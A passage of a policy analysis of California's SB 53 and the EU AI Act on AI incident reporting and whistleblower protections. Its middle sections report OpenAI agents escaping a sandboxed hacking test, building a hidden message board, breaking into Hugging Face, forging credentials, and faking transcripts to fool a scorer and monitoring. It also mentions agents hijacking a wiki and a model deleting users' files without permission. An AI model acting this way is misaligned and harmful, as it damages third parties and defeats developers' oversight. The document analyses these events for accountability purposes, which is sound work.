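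Members of the public can also report incidents. They use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But under the Act, Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. A watchdog could therefore spend months documenting an incident and have no right to have its report read or answered. It can still publish its evidence, which is probably wise because the public records exemption would keep the state's copy from everyone else.

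Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving strong weight to risks such as exposing trade secrets. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting scheme as a substitute if the scheme's rules are at least about as strict as California's. A developer that chose this route could comply without sending California anything, so the state might know less about incidents even if every developer followed the law.

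### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly. Article 55 of the AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines for the developers that signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the two most relevant deadlines, one for cybersecurity breaches and one for serious harm.

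| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of event, three of which require injury or catastrophic harm | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm |
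| Who receives the report | Cal OES | AI Office |
| Models never released | Covered if trained with enough compute | Probably outside the duty |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised totals | Whatever the Commission or the developer chooses to disclose |

The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, and MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* says the aim was consistency. A Commission spokesperson has since said that developers must be precise about the measures they intend to take, which SB 53 doesn't require. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. DLA Piper (2025) explains that those reports go to market surveillance authorities, so the AI Office may be the wrong body for a watchdog to ask about them.

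California is stricter than the EU on unreleased models, because SB 53 can cover a model that its developer never releases. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties Article 55's reporting duty to market access. These limits mattered a lot in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and credentials. A research model that OpenAI never released was mainly responsible, although agents running on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

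Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing whose agents were responsible. It went public on 16 July with *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

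OpenAI staff presented a reconstruction of the incident at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. The published account dates the first message-board entry to 12 May, during training, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. The company rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board running by 8 July.

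METR published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's account. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

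Early accounts described the agents as stealing the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting cheats. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. The difference in motive matters because one of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident depends on deception.

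### Did SB 53 cover it?

The first definition clearly doesn't apply, whatever happened to any model's weights, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The third doesn't apply either because it requires an injury, even though OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

The Hugging Face attack arguably met part of the second definition by involving two of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 counts towards a catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and no known losses at Hugging Face come near the $1 billion threshold.

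That leaves the fourth, which needs no injury but has several conditions that must all be met. Arnold and Llerena reviewed them in July and thought the agents might have met each one, but that it was far from clear they had met them all.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that they had tried hard to hide it. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fake, edit or delete parts of them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked output. A developer would also read the transcripts to find out what an agent had done, so tampering with them looks a lot like subverting monitoring.

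OpenAI would have decent answers to this. All the faking that the investigators saw was small in scale and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents were also trying to fool a check that didn't exist, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never looked at how an agent had obtained its answer. But the definition doesn't require a human target, and it covers techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, which could well include failed attempts. OpenAI's timeline also records agents forging administrator credentials for one of its internal systems on 13 July. A court might treat that as deceiving the developer's controls or as ordinary hacking.

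Another condition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to test hacking against assigned targets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads too much into the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. If every evaluation were exempt, a developer could keep almost any incident out of the law by pointing out that the model was being tested. The first message-board activity, in May, also happened during training rather than in an evaluation.

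The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI, however, called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said it was evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Saying this in public makes it awkward for OpenAI to maintain that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk. Still, the Act doesn't give a baseline for the increase, and OpenAI could say that the incident revealed an existing risk.

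The contrary reading is reasonable, and it became stronger in August, but I wouldn't count on a court accepting it. Coverage is also uncertain because all four definitions require a frontier model. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't tell from that whether the research model passed 10^26 operations.

The state reached its view before most of this evidence was public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for that hearing, summarised the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. It left out the fourth definition, deception, which was the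 only one that might have applied. After the August investigation, Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument about deception.

The timing would have been difficult even if OpenAI had accepted the contrary reading. Counting from the security alert on 19 July, its report would have been due on 3 August, but the METR and Redwood investigators finished their first visit only on 31 July. If "discovery" meant late May, when a team first noticed the agents' activity, the deadline would have passed before the attack on Hugging Face began.

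### Who was told

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed an incident report with Cal OES. It may have filed one voluntarily, and the confidentiality rules would keep that report from the public. OpenAI may also have mentioned the incident in one of its confidential summaries of risks from internal use, if it reassessed those risks afterwards. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but that does not establish whether it filed a report.

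On 31 July, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted a European Commission official who said that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The companies apparently did not use the formal reporting channel, and no public statement since then confirms an Article 55 report on the Hugging Face incident.

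OpenAI could argue that it didn't owe an incident report because the model mainly responsible had never been released. GPT-5.6 Sol complicates that argument because it was a released model and took part in a breach that affected a third party, although it did so during an internal test. Greenblatt put its share of the activity at roughly 5%, and OpenAI says that agents using it copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

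The Commission has confirmed receiving a formal report about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* covered the confirmation on 7 September. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when the report had arrived. As The Next Web pointed out, that date is the one detail an outsider needs to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was reporting under, since nobody has shown that the episode caused measurable harm.

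### How the public found out

In both cases outsiders made the first disclosure. Hugging Face's 16 July post named no developer, but it made the attack public before OpenAI had traced it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. A victim has a strong reason to investigate and can do so without the access a watchdog would need. Disclosure by victims only works, however, when a victim notices the attack and is willing to report it publicly. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, outsiders would have had nothing to find.

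OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found the first three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, according to the Assembly's paper. SB 53 had not required such a review.

The German website had no security team to report the incident. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed its deleted pages from the edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, on a wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. Reuters reporters with sources inside OpenAI established that the company's leaders had known for weeks, which the researchers could not show from their record of the agents'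 activity.

OpenAI then said it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo. It has since disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that lawmakers should expand the current laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company is involved. Under a voluntary system, the developers that disclose the most also attract the most criticism. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California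 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The METR and Redwood investigation produced by far the most detailed evidence about the agents, but OpenAI set its scope. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. These exclusions cover most of what a watchdog would need to check whether the company met a reporting deadline, starting with the date it discovered the problem.

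Wijk and colleagues wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Few watchdogs could pay for that much computing themselves, even if a developer gave them access.

METR has since called for investigations that go further, The Decoder reports. Investigators would establish the basic facts, including which safeguards were active, and then look for root causes. They would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it would suit a follow-up better than a 15-day report.

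### Public incident databases

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor. Their advantage is that they include incidents with fewer than 50 casualties. In July 2026 the OECD's monitor logged reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and whole databases without permission. The entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), classifies this as an incident because the harm was real and significant and the AI system played a pivotal part. SB 53 would require a developer to report the same event only if it also met one of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident.

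The monitor draws on news articles and labels its summaries as AI-generated, so it is better for finding cases than for proving them. It also mixes very different kinds of events. For example, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records a corporate reorganisation, on the reasoning that this could plausibly make future harm more likely. Counts of entries per developer would partly reflect which companies journalists write about.

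These databases also rarely contain the evidence needed to work out what caused an incident, such as an agent's reasoning or the exact conditions of a test. Developers hold that material and can decline to share it. A database entry written in July about the Hugging Face attack could have recorded that agents had broken in, but not that they were trying to fool a scorer.

### What the yearly summary will let a watchdog check

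From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. No figures are known yet. As of August 2026, California's list of reports that agencies owe had an entry for this one, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a due date but no report. At that month's hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

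Outsiders could learn a little from a total. If the first report gives a total of three incidents and they know of none that clearly qualified, they would learn that serious events had happened out of public view, and legislators could ask Cal OES about them. If the total is zero but watchdogs have good evidence of a qualifying incident, they could ask whether the developer failed to report it, Cal OES read the definition differently, or a federal scheme took the report instead.

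A total of zero could mean that the year was safe, or equally that developers missed incidents, chose not to report them or interpreted the fourth definition narrowly. The Hugging Face attack would not count toward the total under Cal OES's current interpretation. A report from the public might not count either, because the summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and Cal OES can decline to review public reports.

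Outsiders will not be able to tell from a total alone whether a particular developer reported on time. They need the company's name, the date it discovered the incident and the date it filed, and anonymisation removes at least the name. With so few large frontier developers, Cal OES may also leave out details that would make a company easy to guess, since it must withhold anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

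The Act doesn't specify which statistics the report must include, so Cal OES has some freedom to make it more useful. It could break the total down by incident definition and by internal use, and give the typical delay between discovery and filing. It could also say how many reports the public submitted and how many of those it reviewed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists remaining tasks for California, including getting enough information on serious incidents to the government. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

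## How employees can report violations, and what protects them

Employees can see much of what developers keep from the public, such as the date someone first noticed a problem. SB 53 gives some of them a protected way to report it, in a new chapter of California's Labor Code that starts at section 1107. The EU has its own reporting tool and a Whistleblower Directive. These protections mostly cover reports to officials or within the company. An employee who gives the same information to a journalist or a watchdog has much weaker protection, and in California perhaps none.

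### Who has protection in California

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights is one kind of critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle this, but until then some employees will have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

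Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It bans retaliation against any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly leaves it in place. Section 1102.5 therefore protects a salesperson who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its safety framework. But only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that doesn't violate any law.

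| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected |
| Contractor, adviser or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected |
| Former employee | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The general law doesn't help contractors much because it protects only employees, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 in *Brown v. City of Inglewood*. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might argue that they are legally an employee, but they would have to win that argument before the law protected them.

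Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, later said he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly, and that developers had reasonable worries about their trade secrets.

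The trade-secret argument isn't very convincing. The protected reports go to officials and the developer's own managers, and the state exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A contractor's report to the attorney general wouldn't give a competitor anything. It would be a much stronger argument if SB 53 protected leaks to the press.

Excluding contractors leaves a big gap because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators such as METR also see material that the public doesn't, but LawAI notes that they have no protection from retaliation, even for helping a government investigation. An evaluator who went to the attorney general could lose all future access to the developer's models.

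Former staff are less clearly protected. A guide to section 1102.5 by the lawyer Kyle Smith (2026) says the section protects current employees, and SB 53 doesn't mention former ones. A covered employee can sue if a developer fires them for making a report. Someone who resigns before contacting the attorney general has a weaker claim if the developer tries to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

Unlike the rest of SB 53, the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk to cover foundation models of any size, so a covered employee can report a danger from a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The employer must still be a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, although Anthropic had already published a framework for SB 53.

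### What they can report, and to whom

To be protected, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

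The violation route is usually easier, because an employee can report a missing transparency report without estimating how many people might die. To use the danger route, the employee must reasonably believe that the danger passes the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. As LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. New York's RAISE Act relies on that law, so a Californian developer's New York staff may be better protected when they report dangers.

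The Public Press goes further and says that SB 53 doesn't protect employees before harm occurs. This seems to confuse two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but this chapter uses them to define who is a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition can exist before anyone gets hurt.

Covered employees can report to:

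- the attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline;
- a "federal authority";
- a person with authority over them;
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI and Luskin (2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*) both doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one, but it almost certainly means California's, because the same official runs the state hotline and must report to the Legislature. Cal OES isn't on the list, even though it receives developers' incident reports. An employee can still report a violation to Cal OES under the general law, which covers any government agency.

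SB 53's list of protected reporting channels also leaves out journalists and watchdogs. LawAI says the law doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even when there is imminent danger. A group like the Midas Project could use an internal email showing that a developer had skipped a test, but the employee who shared it with them would take a serious risk.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how large that risk can be. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from 1 October that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that they had broken its rules on handling such information. The company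 hasn't said what the information was or who received it, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned a violation of SB 53. Even if it did, an outside safety organisation isn't a protected recipient. An employee who sends evidence of a violation to the attorney general has a much stronger defence.

### Silencing contracts and the anonymous channel

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. Such contracts are a problem in the industry. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

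Under SB 53, a developer couldn't use such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the attorney general. It could probably ask the employee not to criticise it in public, because public criticism isn't a protected disclosure. The Act doesn't mention taking back equity. A court might well treat doing so after a protected report as retaliation, but the employee would have to sue to find out.

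Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. Large frontier developers must also have a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and what they have done in response. They must also share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report.

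The updates make it harder for a manager to ignore a report, and an employee who gets three empty ones can take the matter to the attorney general. But LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly stop a developer from trying to identify who made the report. If only four people knew about a skipped test, the developer may easily work out which of them reported it. The Act also doesn't say who should run the channel, so the company could assign it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

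An employee can use the internal channel with a "good faith" belief, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". An employee who honestly reports a hunch has therefore used the channel correctly, but may have no claim under the chapter if the developer works out who sent the report and fires them.

### If the developer retaliates

Companies rarely admit to retaliation, so employees' protection depends heavily on who has to prove what. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and gave a different reason, which she denies.

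Under SB 53, an employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the developer's action against them, even if it wasn't the main reason. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But the executive's concerns, as reported, were about child safety rather than mass casualties, so they would probably have needed to reveal a violation of some law to qualify as a protected report.

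An employee can also ask a court for an order against the retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from reporting. An appeal by the developer doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can get their legal fees paid.

The financial remedies are less clear. Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or damages and that it allows arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of court. LawAI expects employees who win their cases to get damages through existing labour law. Borkenheim reports in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* that, under the general whistleblower law, an employee can't recover fees if the employer shows it would have fired them even without the protected report.

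The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of the total. A private lawsuit is therefore the more serious threat, but it depends on an employee willing to spend years suing a much richer company.

### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the tool accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The AI Office can ask anonymous whistleblowers further questions through a secure inbox.

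The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. SB 53 sets no deadline for California's attorney general to answer an employee.

The tool also accepts a wider range of concerns than SB 53. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), quotes the tool's invitation to report possible violations of the AI Act and other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports employees of frontier developers, says that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the tool's policies,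 so it isn't a neutral reviewer, but it admits that it can't verify how well these protections work in practice.

Until 2 August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting AI Act violations, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, didn't automatically cover their reports. AIWI argued that it already did, because the AI Act is a product safety law. Whistleblowers need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true. The Directive also protects contractors and former workers, and it shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm.

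The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, including through journalists. Article 15 generally requires the whistleblower to have reported to the authorities first without getting appropriate action in time. They can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A safety researcher in France might therefore be legally protected if they told a newspaper something that a colleague in San Francisco couldn't safely disclose.

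AIWI explains that anyone in the world can use the tool, but only people whose employment contracts fall under EU law get the Directive's protection from retaliation. If an engineer on an Irish contract in Dublin and one on a Californian contract in San Francisco reported the same violation by the same developer, only the Dublin engineer would be protected under the Directive.

California law may also fail to protect an engineer who reports to the EU's AI Office. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include the AI Office, which is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. The state's general whistleblower law covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but only if they concern violations of American law. If the same conduct violated both SB 53 and the AI Act, the engineer could argue that the AI Office was a government agency and that the report revealed a violation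 of a state statute, though it would be risky to rely on this argument without legal advice.

Securities law might also protect American employees if their information shows that the company misled investors. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes this as one of the few existing federal routes. Securities law covers fraud rather than danger, so it would help with only some AI safety concerns.

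### A skipped assessment in San Francisco

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for bioweapons risk before release. A safety engineer in San Francisco looks for the results of the latest test and finds an empty folder. Her manager writes, "No time, we'll run it after launch." The developer releases the model anyway and claims in its transparency report that it followed its framework.

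The engineer is probably a covered employee, since assessing this kind of risk is part of her job. If a court disagreed, the general law would still protect her, because the developer has apparently broken two legal duties by not complying with its framework and by making a misleading statement about its compliance. She doesn't have to show that the model could kill 50 people. The empty folder and the message should give her reasonable cause, even if it turns out that another team had run the test and saved the results elsewhere.

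If the framework had committed the company to the test only "where appropriate", she would have much less reason to think skipping it was a violation. She could report the danger instead, but would need reasonable cause to believe it was catastrophic.

She might start with the anonymous internal channel. If she reports on 1 March 2027, she should get an update by about 1 April, and the directors should learn of her report within the quarter. She can instead go straight to the attorney general, because SB 53 doesn't require her to report internally first. She should not send the manager's message to a watchdog.

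Say the developer lays her off in May, along with 30 other people. She would have to show that her report was probably one of the reasons she was chosen. An email her manager sent the day after the report, calling her "not a team player", would help. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have chosen her anyway, such as a layoff list from February with her name on it. She could also ask a court to block the layoff in the meantime.

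If the developer also sells the model in the EU and the model counts as posing systemic risk, the skipped test may violate Article 55 of the AI Act. She could send the same evidence to the AI Office on 1 March. It should confirm receipt by 10 March, tell her by 19 March whether it can take the case, and give her feedback by around the start of June. The AI Office has technical staff and could demand the developer's test records. But if the developer fired her for this report, she would have no EU protection and only an untested argument for protection in California. It would be safer for her to report to the attorney general first, and to see a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

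Her colleague in Dublin has strong protection for a report to the AI Office, but SB 53 probably doesn't protect him if he contacts California's attorney general, because his contract isn't under Californian law.

### The federal bill

Congress could give American employees more uniform protection, but it has been slow. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the whistleblower bill's best chance of getting a vote. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. If Grassley's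 bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. Employees could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and the developer couldn't force the case into arbitration under an agreement signed before the dispute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill.

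Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Act could still leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models. It could also leave out employees who report violations of state AI law, which would include many reports under SB 53. They add that the Act should expressly ban employers from taking back equity, since an AI researcher's shares can be worth far more than their salary.

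### What is known about how well the channels work

No counts of reports are publicly known yet for either California or the EU tool. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports, like the one Cal OES will produce on incidents. It will include only reports the attorney general has reviewed, so it will leave out those that stayed inside the company or went only to a federal authority, and it may leave out those from employees who aren't covered. A low total will be as ambiguous as a low incident count, since employees may have been too afraid to report.

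The summary must protect employees' confidentiality. SB 53 gives the reports themselves less protection. The attorney general or Cal OES may share them with other parts of government, as they can with incident reports, and the risks they must consider before doing so don't include exposing the employee. LawAI also notes that California's external channels don't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality, whereas the AI Office's tool does.

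There is little evidence on whether employees trust these channels. AIWI surveyed insiders at frontier developers in 2025 and published comments from two of them, who both wanted a dedicated reporting channel. One wanted to feel certain that using it was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI campaigns for such channels and chose which comments to publish, so these two can't show how common this view is. The Future of Life Institute grades developers' whistleblowing policies as one part of its overall grades, but a good written policy doesn't mean that people dare to use it.

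Whoever receives a report must also be able to understand it. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the responsible agencies and their resources. If an employee reports a serious danger but no violation, the law would protect the employee without requiring anyone to act on the warning. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case.

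Support groups can help before it gets that far. AIWI, which employees can contact anonymously, puts them in touch with lawyers who work for free. It also offers technical expertise, since an employee may not know whether a strange test result is a sign of danger or just a bug. The Signals Network, another nonprofit, represents whistleblowers in the tech industry. Employees should talk to a lawyer before sharing confidential documents with any of these groups, because SB 53 doesn't list the groups as protected recipients.

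### Resigning in public

Two employees went public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making these decisions alone.

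Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Speaking for himself, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

David Robinson then resigned from OpenAI in early October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he cited the Hugging Face break-in. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson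 warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) covers an interview in which he repeated that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

SB 53 would have done little for either of them. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he may not have been a covered employee. Both men were speaking to the public, and by leaving they had given up the jobs that the law would have protected. But they could explain their concerns in their own words, without fitting them into the definition of a catastrophic risk.

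Their resignations got far more attention than a confidential report would have, but they gave the attorney general little to act on. Neither racing to build superintelligence nor having a broken culture violates SB 53. A misleading safety report can, and Robinson's old job would have put him in a good position to recognize one. If an employee in that position reported it to the attorney general, the public might see only a slightly higher number in the yearly summary.

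## How California has acted on alleged violations

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek a fine from a developer under SB 53, so employees and watchdogs with evidence of a violation have to persuade his office to pursue it. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing on the new law by the law firm Jenner & Block, anticipated that he would try to enforce it. The Midas Project has since publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 twice. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that suit was over the break-in at Hugging Face and relied on much older laws.

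### From an allegation to a fine

The attorney general can seek a fine from a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a document that SB 53 requires, or leaves out required content;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its safety framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
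- fails to comply with its own framework.

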